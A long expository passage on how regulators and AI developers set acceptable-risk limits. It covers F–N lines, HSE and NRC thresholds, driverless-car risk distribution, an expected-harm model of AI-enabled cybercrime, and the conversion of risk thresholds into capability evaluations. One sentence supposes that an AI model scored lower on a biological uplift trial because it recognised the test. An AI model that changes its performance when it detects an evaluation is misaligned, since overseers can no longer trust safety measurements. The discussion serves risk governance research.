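The reply is weaker in other cases. It does not imply that a company may kill a particular person and pay $14.2 million, because the figure is based on what people would pay to avoid a tiny chance of death. It also does little to settle cases where one group takes the risk and another gets the money.

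Fundamental rights are even harder to put on a common scale. The EU's AI Act treats threats to them as risks, alongside threats to health and safety. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that rights such as dignity, privacy and non-discrimination are too open to interpretation to measure without first making value judgements. Someone has to choose which concept of the right to use, how to turn it into a metric, and how to combine it with the other harms being counted.

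Suppose a hiring system screens 100 applicants from each of two groups. Fifty people in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified, and the system selects exactly those 70. The system does not discriminate if discrimination means making more mistakes about one group, but there is a gap of 30 percentage points if it means selecting the groups at different rates.

An economist could extend the earlier reply by asking people what they would pay to avoid a small chance of unfair rejection. Courts already award money for discrimination, and governments decide how much to spend on enforcing the law against it. But a right is partly meant to hold even when other people would pay a great deal to override it, and adding up everyone's willingness to pay leaves that out. One alternative is to report harms to rights separately from other harms. Another is to prohibit certain conduct whatever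 its estimated risk, as the AI Act does with some kinds of social scoring. Both avoid a dubious exchange rate between harms to rights and other harms, but with separate figures somebody must still decide what to do when one improves and another gets worse.

### One large accident or many small ones

Even when every harm is a death, adding them up involves a choice about disasters. Engineers often handle it with an F–N line, where *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people. The limit has the form

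*F* ≤ *C* ÷ *N*^α

Here *C* is the highest acceptable frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets how quickly the limit tightens as the death toll rises. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −α.

Suppose *C* is 1 in 1,000 a year. The limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is then 1 in 100,000 a year with a slope of −1, and 1 in 10 million a year with a slope of −2. Engineers call the first line risk-neutral because it requires accidents with ten times the deaths to be ten times less likely, and the second risk-averse because it requires them to be a hundred times less likely. According to *Flood risk evaluation*, an engineering textbook chapter, the Netherlands uses the steeper line for individual industrial installations, and the usual justification is public aversion to large death tolls.

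The steeper line in effect treats one accident that kills 100 people as equal to 10,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some of that extra weight may reflect real additional harm, such as overwhelmed hospitals or a town that never recovers. The rest needs another defence, and *Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* (Thoma 2024) describes one from recent decision theory, on which people can be rationally cautious even about things they value for their own sake. Someone could value every life equally and still prefer saving ten people for certain to a slightly better than even chance of saving 20. If that is reasonable, minimising expected deaths is not the only rational policy. That would not settle whether a government may be cautious in this way on behalf of other people when doing so leads to more deaths on average.

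Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that the lines themselves are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Two hypothetical plants, judged against the line with a slope of −1, illustrate the problem. Plant A can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens twice in 100,000 years. That is double the limit, so A fails. Plant B lies exactly on the line for every death toll from 1 to 1,000, so it passes. Yet A causes 0.002 expected deaths a year and B about 0.0075, nearly four times as many, and only B can kill 1,000 people at once. B passes despite this because the limit applies to each death toll separately, not to the total expected deaths.

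Evans and Verlander would instead give every possible accident a score for how bad it is, multiply each score by the accident's probability, and minimise the sum. This removes the inconsistency and requires somebody to state openly how much worse 100 deaths in one accident are than 100 deaths in separate accidents, a judgement that is only implicit in the slope of an F–N line.

### Who bears the harm

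Suppose a fleet of driverless cars would kill 1,000 fewer car occupants than human drivers do but 100 more pedestrians, so that total deaths fall by 900. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote this example from the transport researcher Noah Goodall to show that a total leaves out who is killed. They argue that the public is unlikely to accept shifting risk onto an identifiable group, especially a vulnerable one such as pedestrians or children. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if the total falls.

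Following that recommendation here would mean 900 more deaths. Koopman and Widen's argument is also mostly a prediction about what people will accept, and people can be wrong. A better reason to object to the fleet is that more pedestrians die while people in cars benefit. The strength of this objection depends on how much the two groups overlap. Where nearly everyone both drives and walks, the fleet could make almost everyone safer, though children and people who cannot afford a car would still be at greater risk.

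A regulator could try to build fairness into the total by giving pedestrian deaths more weight. At a weight of 10, the 100 additional pedestrian deaths cancel the 1,000 deaths prevented, and at any higher weight the fleet fails. The regulator cannot get the weight from crash data, but can use the data to calculate separate totals for each group, without which nobody would notice that harm had shifted to pedestrians.

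Whether a car is "safer than a human driver" also depends on which human drivers are the baseline. Koopman and Widen describe a new robotaxi on empty city streets in good weather. Its makers could compare it with the average human driver, whose car is 12 years old and who sometimes drives in snow or after drinking. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. A government might exclude drunk drivers from the baseline because it thinks a machine should have to match a sober driver, and that would be a policy decision.

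A badly chosen baseline can make a harmful feature look helpful. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car that has 10 per cent fewer fatal crashes than average, entirely because of its automatic emergency braking. Switching on the computer driver makes the car more dangerous, though still safer than the older cars around it. They call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis in which early users of one real automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment, but still did much better than the US fleet as a whole. Whether the feature improved safety depends on whether the alternative is an average car or the same car with the feature off.

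Some developers no longer rely on a single figure. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favaro (2023), who leads a safety team at the robotaxi company Waymo, describes how the company instead uses a "safety case", a structured argument with supporting evidence that a vehicle is safe for a particular use. A safety case can include separate results for pedestrians and passengers, but if those results conflict, the company or its regulator still has to decide which matters more.

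### A worked case: AI and cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply expected harm to a danger that nobody can yet count directly. AI companies word their thresholds for cyber risk so differently that outsiders cannot compare them, and the researchers wanted to translate them into a common unit, dollars of harm per year. Their basic formula is

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

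They divide cybercrime into ten categories, from mass fraud by unskilled criminals to attacks by states. For each, they estimate the marginal risk, meaning the harm that AI adds to what would happen anyway.

One category is business fraud by impersonation. The assumed baseline without AI is 2 million attempts a year, of which 17 per cent succeed and cost $250,000 each, for a total of $85 billion. AI is assumed to add 15 per cent more attempts, or 300,000, and a fifth of these succeed at the same cost, which adds $15 billion. Across all ten categories, the estimated additional harm is $67.9 billion a year for an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, if it were open to the public through an ordinary online service.

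The inputs have very different standing:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a simulated company network | 6 of 10 attempts | Measured, though in a test environment |
| Existing harm from cybercrime | $500 billion a year (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Partly measured: other researchers scaled up national surveys and security spending |
| Split of that harm into ten categories | $12 billion to $100 billion each | Guessed, to fit the $500 billion total |
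| Additional attempts due to AI | 2% to 20%, by category | Guessed |
| Success rate of additional attempts outside the tested categories | 0.1% to 30% | Guessed |
| What counts as harm | Includes spending on defence; excludes stolen intellectual property and lost reputation | Chosen |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | Zero in the main result | Chosen |
| Effect of restricting access to the model | From double the public exposure to almost none | Guessed |
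| Level for comparison | $1 billion | Chosen |

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They describe their values as illustrative, call the result a first-pass calibration, not a forecast, and warn against using it for release decisions without independent validation. They do not carry the uncertainty in each input through to the total. They also treat the categories as separate, although passwords stolen in one can be used for extortion in another.

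The $500 billion anchor has the largest effect because every dollar figure is proportional to it. The $67.9 billion figure falls to $13.6 billion at the bottom of the anchor's range and rises to $135.8 billion at the top. The anchor also depends on which losses are counted. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which the researchers treat as a lower bound because many victims never report.

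The one direct measurement of an AI model has surprisingly little effect on the total harm. If the model had failed all ten attempts in the simulated network, the total would still have been $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from simpler crimes that the test does not cover. The researchers acknowledge that the large share from these crimes reflects how they divided up the $500 billion and is not an independent finding. A second estimate of the tested success rate, built up from the separate stages of an attack, is 8.4 per cent instead of 60, and the researchers do not resolve the discrepancy. Using the lower rate would cut the harm in the two affected categories from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

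Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses and block fraud. In one scenario, the researchers assume that defensive AI cancels up to three-quarters of the additional harm from the two least skilled groups of attackers and none of the harm from more skilled attackers, which lowers the total to $30.7 billion. Nobody measured that benefit, and the researchers say their belief that defences are mature in this area is their own judgement. The $30.7 billion figure therefore depends on a generous assumption and is not an estimate of net harm.

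Another choice, by contrast, lowers the estimate: the calculation counts only additional attempts and assumes that existing ones still succeed at their old rate. If AI also raised the success rate of the 2 million existing impersonation attempts from 17 to 20 per cent, that category alone would add another $15 billion.

The researchers then compare their totals with $1 billion, a figure they take from US state laws on catastrophic AI risk. The total for public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of the anchor, and they present this as their most robust result. The total for access limited to vetted customers is $0.32 billion, but it depends on guesses about how well vetting works. The researchers want auditors to replace those guesses with measurements. The trigger they propose for extra safeguards does not depend on any of these dollar figures.

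The laws' $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The researchers point this out and say they use the $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. Even so, the mismatch largely determines the result, because existing cybercrime already costs 500 times the reference, so any model that increased it by more than 0.2 per cent would exceed the limit. A like-for-like comparison would measure how often AI causes a billion-dollar incident. Only two of the ten categories have an average cost above $1 billion, and on the researchers' inputs AI adds about one successful attack in those two every 380 years. That figure understates the danger, because some attacks in the other categories would cost far more than average, but it gives a very different impression from "68 times the limit", even though both come from the same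 model.

The same laws also imply an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, because they treat harm to more than 50 people and damage of more than $1 billion as alternative triggers. If the two are equivalent, a death is worth about $20 million. The Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, which would make $1 billion equivalent to about 70 deaths. But legislators may have just picked two round numbers that sounded catastrophic. The first trigger also covers serious injuries, so a strict reading would price an injury at $20 million too. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues count casualties and leave out the conversion to dollars, which they consider contestable. Anyone who wants to add the biological and cyber risks together still has to make that conversion.

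## Setting the level of acceptable risk

People who agree on which harms to count, and how to add them up, can still disagree about how much harm is too much. Regulators have usually based their limits on a fact, such as the dangers people already live with or the reliability engineers already achieve. Each argument of this kind also needs a premise about why that fact should decide what other people have to put up with.

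### What people already tolerate

Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that accident statistics could show what level of risk society finds acceptable. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies. For each activity, he divided the number of deaths by the hours people spent exposed to it. He then compared this risk with the activity's benefit in dollars, which he estimated from what people spent on it or what it added to their incomes.

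For about the same benefit, people seemed to accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as the public electricity supply. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr's criterion for nuclear power was the record of conventional power stations, which he put at about four deaths a year per million kilowatts of capacity.

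His method depends on the assumption that people should go on tolerating whatever risks they tolerate now. But a miner may have taken a dangerous job because the town had no other, and a power station's neighbours may never have heard how many people its smoke kills. Sorting activities into voluntary and involuntary also takes judgement. Driving is voluntary for someone on a Sunday outing but hardly for someone with no other way to get to work.

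Surveys are another way to find out what people accept, as Otway and Cohen noted in *Revealed Preferences* (1975), their comments on Starr's work. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly, and respondents thought many existing activities were too dangerous. That counts against Starr's assumption that society has already found an acceptable balance, although people can tell a researcher that driving ought to be safer without giving anything up to make it so.

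### A small addition to existing risks

American nuclear regulators compared the danger from nuclear power with the dangers people already faced. Since 1954 the law had required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, two official inquiries urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its safety objectives better. The commissioners settled on a set of safety goals in 1986, after several drafts. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history the NRC published in 2025, describes those drafts.

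The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first stated a general goal that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. It then set two numerical limits. For an average person within a mile of the plant's boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. In the 1980s about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the annual limits were roughly 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

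The commissioners took the 5 in 10,000 from death statistics but chose the 0.1 per cent themselves, though many in the industry had asked for 1 per cent. They reasoned that 0.1 per cent is low enough for people living or working nearby to have no special concern about the plant, and added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant. This reasoning holds only if a company may impose a danger on its neighbours when that danger is a small enough fraction of the dangers they already face. A neighbour who thinks that nobody may endanger her for profit without her consent will reject both 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent.

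The distances also affected how strict the goals were. A 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over people within 50 miles. Exposure generally falls with distance, so reducing the radius to 10 miles made the same percentage harder to meet. Because the goal limits average risk, the number of people within that radius doesn't affect whether a plant meets it. A plant exactly at the cancer limit would cause 0.02 expected deaths a year if 10,000 people lived within the radius, and 2 a year if a million did.

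A proportional limit also loosens when life becomes more dangerous. Drug overdoses have pushed the American accidental death rate well above its level in the 1980s. Recalculating the limit for prompt deaths today would therefore make it more lenient, even though the reactors and the neighbours' interests have not changed.

In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety had instead compared nuclear power with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than 2. The final policy kept the idea in a second goal, which was that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. This argument depends on society getting the electricity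 from somewhere. It would be weaker if people could manage with less electricity, or if a much safer source became available.

### Two limits with a range between them

British regulators use an upper and a lower limit on risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, explained these limits in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), written in response to a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. The document distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk live with it in return for some benefit, and expect somebody to keep it under review and reduce it where possible. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is.

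HSE's officials first found that the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced a higher risk. The officials made 1 in 1,000 the limit of tolerable risk at work. They decided that the limit for a member of the public living near a large industrial plant had to be at least ten times stricter, which gave 1 in 10,000. They remarked that this happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

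The data on dangerous jobs do not show why the limit for the public should be ten times stricter rather than five or fifty. Applying Starr's ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks in the same way would have given a public limit of 1 in a million. Most people would agree that someone who never chose a risk deserves more protection than someone paid to take it, but deciding how much more is a value judgement.

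HSE set the lower limit at 1 in a million a year, about the risk of being electrocuted at home. It argued that a risk of that size does not worry people or change how they behave, provided there is some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. Below that level, HSE thought it unreasonable to consider further improvements that cost money.

The limits also depended on what engineers could achieve. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into another proposed nuclear station, at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because a new station could broadly meet it. People living near an old chemical works have the same interest in staying alive as people living near a new nuclear station, so the difference between the two figures reflects the cost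 of protecting them.

Between the two limits, the owner of a plant must meet the ALARP test. An invented case shows what that can require. A safety measure would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 100 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and would last 30 years:

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × 100 people × 30 years = 0.27 expected deaths prevented

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £0.54 million. A simple cost-benefit test would require the measure only if it cost less than that. ALARP requires it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The owner must spend up to about £1.6 million if "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, and up to £5.4 million if it means more than ten times.

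A measure costing £3 million would therefore be compulsory on one reading and optional on the other. The law does not fix the multiple. British nuclear inspectors told the Sizewell inquiry that they would use a multiple of up to 3 for workers and about 10 for members of the public facing higher risks. Using 10 instead of 3 changes the result more than a threefold error in the estimate of lives saved would.

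Most decisions fall in this middle range. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, so the industry's risk was already about a twentieth of the limit for workers. Unlike a pure comparison of costs and benefits, the upper limits still guarantee every individual a minimum of protection, whatever the benefits of the activity.

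Regulators sometimes act on risks below the lower limit. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, which is below the limit, but HSE still pursued landlords who endangered tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although such deaths were rare. In both cases the public seems to have cared about negligence and the vulnerability of the victims, which an average death rate does not measure.

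HSE's limit for large accidents came from a political decision about one site. In the 1970s and 1980s, Parliament discussed the danger from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE drew on that judgement for its criterion that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years at any major industrial site. The criterion has the merit of drawing on a real case weighed by elected politicians, but applying their judgement elsewhere assumes that other communities would benefit as much and have as little choice about the risk.

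### One in a million

For substances that may cause cancer, American regulators have often treated a lifetime risk of one in a million as negligible. The figure came out of work in 1961 by Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, of the National Cancer Institute, on estimating safe doses from animal experiments. They needed a number for "virtually safe" and suggested a risk of 1 in 100 million.

The Food and Drug Administration took up the suggestion in 1973. Federal law allowed farmers to give livestock a cancer-causing drug only if no residue could be found in the meat, and better instruments kept finding smaller residues. The agency therefore had to decide how sensitive a test needed to be. It proposed that tests be able to detect any residue posing a lifetime risk above 1 in 100 million, but its 1977 rule changed the figure to 1 in a million because the agency considered the original unduly limiting.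 The new figure later spread to rules on pesticides, drinking water and polluted land. Kathryn Kelly traced this history in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991) and found no scientific or social analysis behind the figure.

A convention can still be sensible without such an analysis. If 340 million Americans all faced a lifetime risk of one in a million, about five would die of it each year, and regulators with limited staff have larger risks to address. But this defence depends on judging each small risk separately. A thousand substances, each just within the limit, would together kill about 5,000 people a year.

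The figure also depends on how cautiously assessors estimate the risk. A course text from the Open University explains that a one-in-a-million estimate of this kind is an upper bound, and that the true risk is probably much lower and could be zero. A regulator who kept the number but switched to best estimates would allow riskier exposures without appearing to change the standard.

The time period is just as easy to overlook. HSE's lower limit is one in a million *a year*, or about 1 in 14,000 over a 70-year life. The British limit sounds identical to a limit of one in a million over a lifetime, but it allows about 70 times the risk.

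### Targets from engineering

Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour started with the accident record. Regulators found that serious accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours and that system failures caused about a tenth of them. They reasoned that new designs should do no worse, so all system failures together could cause no more than one accident in 10 million flight-hours. Then they assumed that an airliner has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

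European guidance describes the assumption of 100 such conditions as arbitrary. An airliner with 1,000, each exactly at the limit, would crash from system failures alone as often as the older airplanes crashed from all causes. The argument also assumes that the older airplanes' crash rate was acceptable as an upper limit. People kept flying, which is some evidence that it was. But they were reacting to the number of crashes in the news, and at the same rate per hour, ten times as much traffic produces ten times as many crashes.

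IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, leaves the level of acceptable risk to its users. It defines four safety integrity levels. A system that acts only in an emergency, such as an automatic shut-off valve, meets level 1 if it fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 times when needed. Level 2 is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and each further level is ten times stricter.

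Engineers find the level they need by comparing how often the danger arises with how often the accident would be tolerable. Suppose the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and would kill an operator if the shut-off failed. A company that will tolerate such a death once in 5,000 years needs a shut-off that fails no more than once in 500 emergencies, which is level 2. If it will tolerate the death only once in 50,000 years, it needs level 3. Engineers can show that a valve meets level 3, but somebody else has to decide how often a death is tolerable.

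Many companies take that number from HSE's 2001 booklet. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry uses such targets. One easy mistake is to compare each hazard separately with a limit meant for the whole plant. If twenty hazards each expose a neighbour to a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, each looks well within the limit, but the total risk is 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the British maximum.

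### "Significant" risk in court

In 1980 the US Supreme Court had to decide how dangerous a workplace must be before the government may regulate it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in air to 1. OSHA's policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, the justices struck down the new limit by five votes to four.

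Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, reasoned that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk, so OSHA first had to show that workers faced a "significant" risk. He considered a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, he thought a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act on it. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to choose a level between them, acknowledging that the choice would rest largely on policy. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had never imposed such a requirement, and that it would leave workers unprotected against dangers nobody could yet quantify.

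Even the easy example depends on what counts as a single risk. Someone who has eight drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 200,000 drinks. If each carries a one-in-a-billion risk, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 5,000.

OSHA has since used a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life as its main reference point. When it reissued the benzene limit of 1 part per million in 1987, it estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would kill 95 workers in every 1,000, and that exposure at the new limit would still kill 10. The remaining risk was ten times the reference point, but OSHA did not think industry could feasibly go lower. OSHA therefore used the reference point to help decide whether it could act, but based the limit itself on what technology and cost allowed.

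### Accepting options rather than risks

Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that the search for an acceptable level of risk is misconceived. People choose among options, each with some risk, costs and benefits, rather than accepting risks in isolation. The risk they end up with depends on which options they had, what they knew about them and what they cared about. If any of these changes, the best option may carry a different risk, so no single level is acceptable in all circumstances.

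Suppose a town's drinking water gives each resident a 10 in 100,000 chance of death a year. The town can do nothing, install a filter for £1 million that cuts the risk to 4 in 100,000, or pipe in water from elsewhere for £20 million and cut it to 1 in 100,000. It chooses the filter. A regulator could not infer from this that 4 in 100,000 is the level of risk the residents find acceptable, because if a filter that cut the risk to 2 in 100,000 came on sale at the same price, they would buy that one without having become any more cautious. Their choice of the first filter also doesn't show that they should accept a 4 in 100,000 risk from a factory that does nothing for them.

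This is a serious objection to Starr's method, and to any argument that people must accept a new risk because they live with a larger one. Fischhoff and his colleagues called such arguments "bootstrapping", because they justify future arrangements by past ones. The group also examined expert judgement and formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis, and concluded that none of the three approaches was adequate by itself. The coal comparison is stronger than most because it is between two ways to generate the same electricity.

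The argument works best when the people who choose an option also bear its risks, as in the town. A chemical company may weigh all its options and find that even the best one for the country as a whole leaves a few families in serious danger. Those families did not choose the option, and its ranking first overall gives them no particular reason to accept it.

### The case for fixed limits

Equal protection is the strongest reason for a fixed limit. In the invented ALARP case, suppose that only 10 people live near the plant instead of 100. The measure would prevent 0.027 expected deaths, worth £54,000, and the owner would have to spend at most about £160,000 or £540,000 on it, depending on the multiple. Each neighbour faces the same danger as before, but the owner has to spend only a tenth as much to reduce it, because fewer people share it. A maximum risk of 1 in 10,000 protects each person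 equally, however many neighbours they have.

Fixed limits are also predictable. A company that wants to build a plant can find out in advance what it must achieve, and residents can object when it falls short. If regulators compared every option case by case, neither would know the requirement until late in the process, and a company with good lawyers could keep proposing new options. A common limit makes it harder for officials to be lenient towards a favoured industry.

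This kind of consistency can lead to more deaths, though. Spending £10 million to cut ten people's annual risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 would prevent 0.03 expected deaths over 30 years. The same money spent on road junctions might prevent five. A government that insists on the limit must think that nobody should face more than a certain danger for other people's benefit, even when the money could save more lives elsewhere. Many people agree, up to a point, and HSE allows risks above its upper limit for "exceptional reasons".

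Fischhoff and his colleagues could accept much of this. A fixed limit is one option, which a government can compare with a looser limit or with case-by-case decisions. The government may have good reasons to choose a fixed limit, including fairness and ease of enforcement, even if no risk is acceptable merely because of its size. Those reasons depend on the situation for which the government chose the limit, so they may not apply when somebody uses the number for something else.

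### Borrowing a number for AI

Applying established limits to AI is attractive because regulators would not have to debate acceptable risk from scratch. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan of the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, look for lessons in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. They acknowledge that no other sector shares all the key features of advanced AI, which include the potential for large-scale, irreversible harm that is hard to predict and can cross borders. They mainly recommend adopting these industries' procedure, in which government agencies define acceptable risk after weighing a technology's benefits, and developers have to prove that they meet the definition.

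Anyone who wants a numerical limit has to choose one. Behrens and Özcan report that American regulators want the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, while the French use 1 in 100,000 and the British rely more on ALARP. Limits from a single regulator can differ far more than that. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk would then be 1 in 10,000 a year, exactly HSE's maximum for a member of the public. HSE's limit for large accidents allows an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years. If that limit tightens in proportion to the number of deaths, it allows an accident that kills 8 billion people once in 800 billion years, which is 80 million times stricter than the limit on individual risk.

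HSE did not intend either figure for this purpose, and it warns that its limit for large accidents may not be suitable even for a dam failure. The maximum of 1 in 10,000 came from a comparison with dangerous jobs, and it applies to a single plant, where an accident could kill people nearby but would leave the rest of the country intact. Neither limit accounts for the future lives that extinction would prevent.

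The other arguments also have gaps when applied to AI. Starr's depends on a long period in which people have lived with a technology and adjusted to its dangers. The aviation target depends on an accident record. The NRC's 0.1 per cent was meant to reassure the people near one plant, whereas a widely used AI model can affect people anywhere, who may face the risks of dozens of models at once. The NRC also left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers that AI developers' thresholds are supposed to control.

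An old limit can still shift the burden of argument to those who want to exceed it. If the law forbids a chemical company to expose its neighbours to more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, an AI company that wants to expose everybody to more should have to justify the higher risk. It might answer that AI will bring much larger benefits, including medical advances that save more lives than AI endangers. HSE makes a similar point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines. That answer would be relevant, but the company would need evidence for the benefits and would have to show that there was no safer way to get them.

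## Turning an acceptable risk into a test for an AI model

Suppose a government has weighed AI's benefits and set a limit on the deaths it may cause. An AI developer still could not check a new model against that limit, because nobody can count the deaths a model will cause before people start using it. The developer has to work backwards from the limit to something it can test.

In the method Koessler and colleagues set out, someone first defines the risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. They use it to find the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. Finally, the developer needs an evaluation, which tests what the AI model can do, and a score at which the developer will treat the capability threshold as crossed.

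### From a limit on deaths to a pass mark

In an invented case, the limit says that an AI model may add no more than one expected death a year from biological attacks. Analysts estimate that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the AI model, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people:

20 attempts × 0.0001 × 1,000 deaths = 2 expected deaths a year

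The limit lets this rise to 3, so the AI model may raise each group's chance of success to 1.5 in 10,000. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to make a group 50 per cent more likely to succeed. Nobody can test that directly either. The developer might ask volunteers to write laboratory plans, some with the AI model's help and some without, and treat the threshold as crossed if the plans written with help score 50 per cent higher.

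The 50 per cent figure depends on a guess about the number of groups. With 200 groups instead of 20, the same limit would allow an increase of only 5 per cent. The capability threshold also stays fixed when the number of groups changes. If that number later doubles, an AI model just under the threshold will add two expected deaths a year, and no test of the model will show this. A plan with 50 per cent more marks also may not be 50 per cent more likely to work. Someone who saw only the pass mark could not tell that it began as a limit of one death a year, or that it might now allow ten.

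Anthropic has run trials roughly like this. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company decided in advance to look for a doubling of scores on laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while the next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 means very little. Opus 4.6 may also have done worse because it recognised the test.

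Doubling a model's test score does not necessarily double the risk, and even when the risk doubles, the increase can be large or small. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose a group has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the planning right and, if it does, a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing everything after that. Its overall chance is 1 in 20,000. An AI model that makes good planning certain would double this to 1 in 10,000, an increase of only 5 in 100,000.

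Koessler and colleagues argue that the threshold should limit the absolute increase in risk, since 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more deaths from shark attacks. Anterola and colleagues sketch a biological threshold that uses a ratio, which ignores how large the original chance was. They count a model's help only at the stages that need materials or practical skill, because these are the main obstacles for attackers. Those stages also have the fewest tests, and Anterola and colleagues list none aimed specifically at delivering a weapon. They present their threshold as a specification to be used once someone supplies the missing estimates.

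### Informing a decision without making it

A capability threshold that rests on so many guesses is hard to defend as the sole basis for a decision. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve. If an estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the developer might have to run more thorough tests, or tell its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. The developer would also consult the risk threshold when setting capability thresholds, but could depart from it. For example, it might keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient because the capability brings large benefits, or because the developer has good reason to distrust the risk estimate.

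They argue for risk thresholds partly because setting a limit before seeing the estimate imposes discipline. They also argue that a limit on harm avoids restricting models or abilities that turn out to be harmless. Such a limit ties estimates to action, whereas a developer without one could commission a risk estimate, read it and carry on. It also leaves developers free to find better or cheaper safeguards, while a law that listed today's safeguards might keep them in place after they had stopped being useful. This freedom means that regulators would have to check each developer's estimates, and perhaps produce their own.

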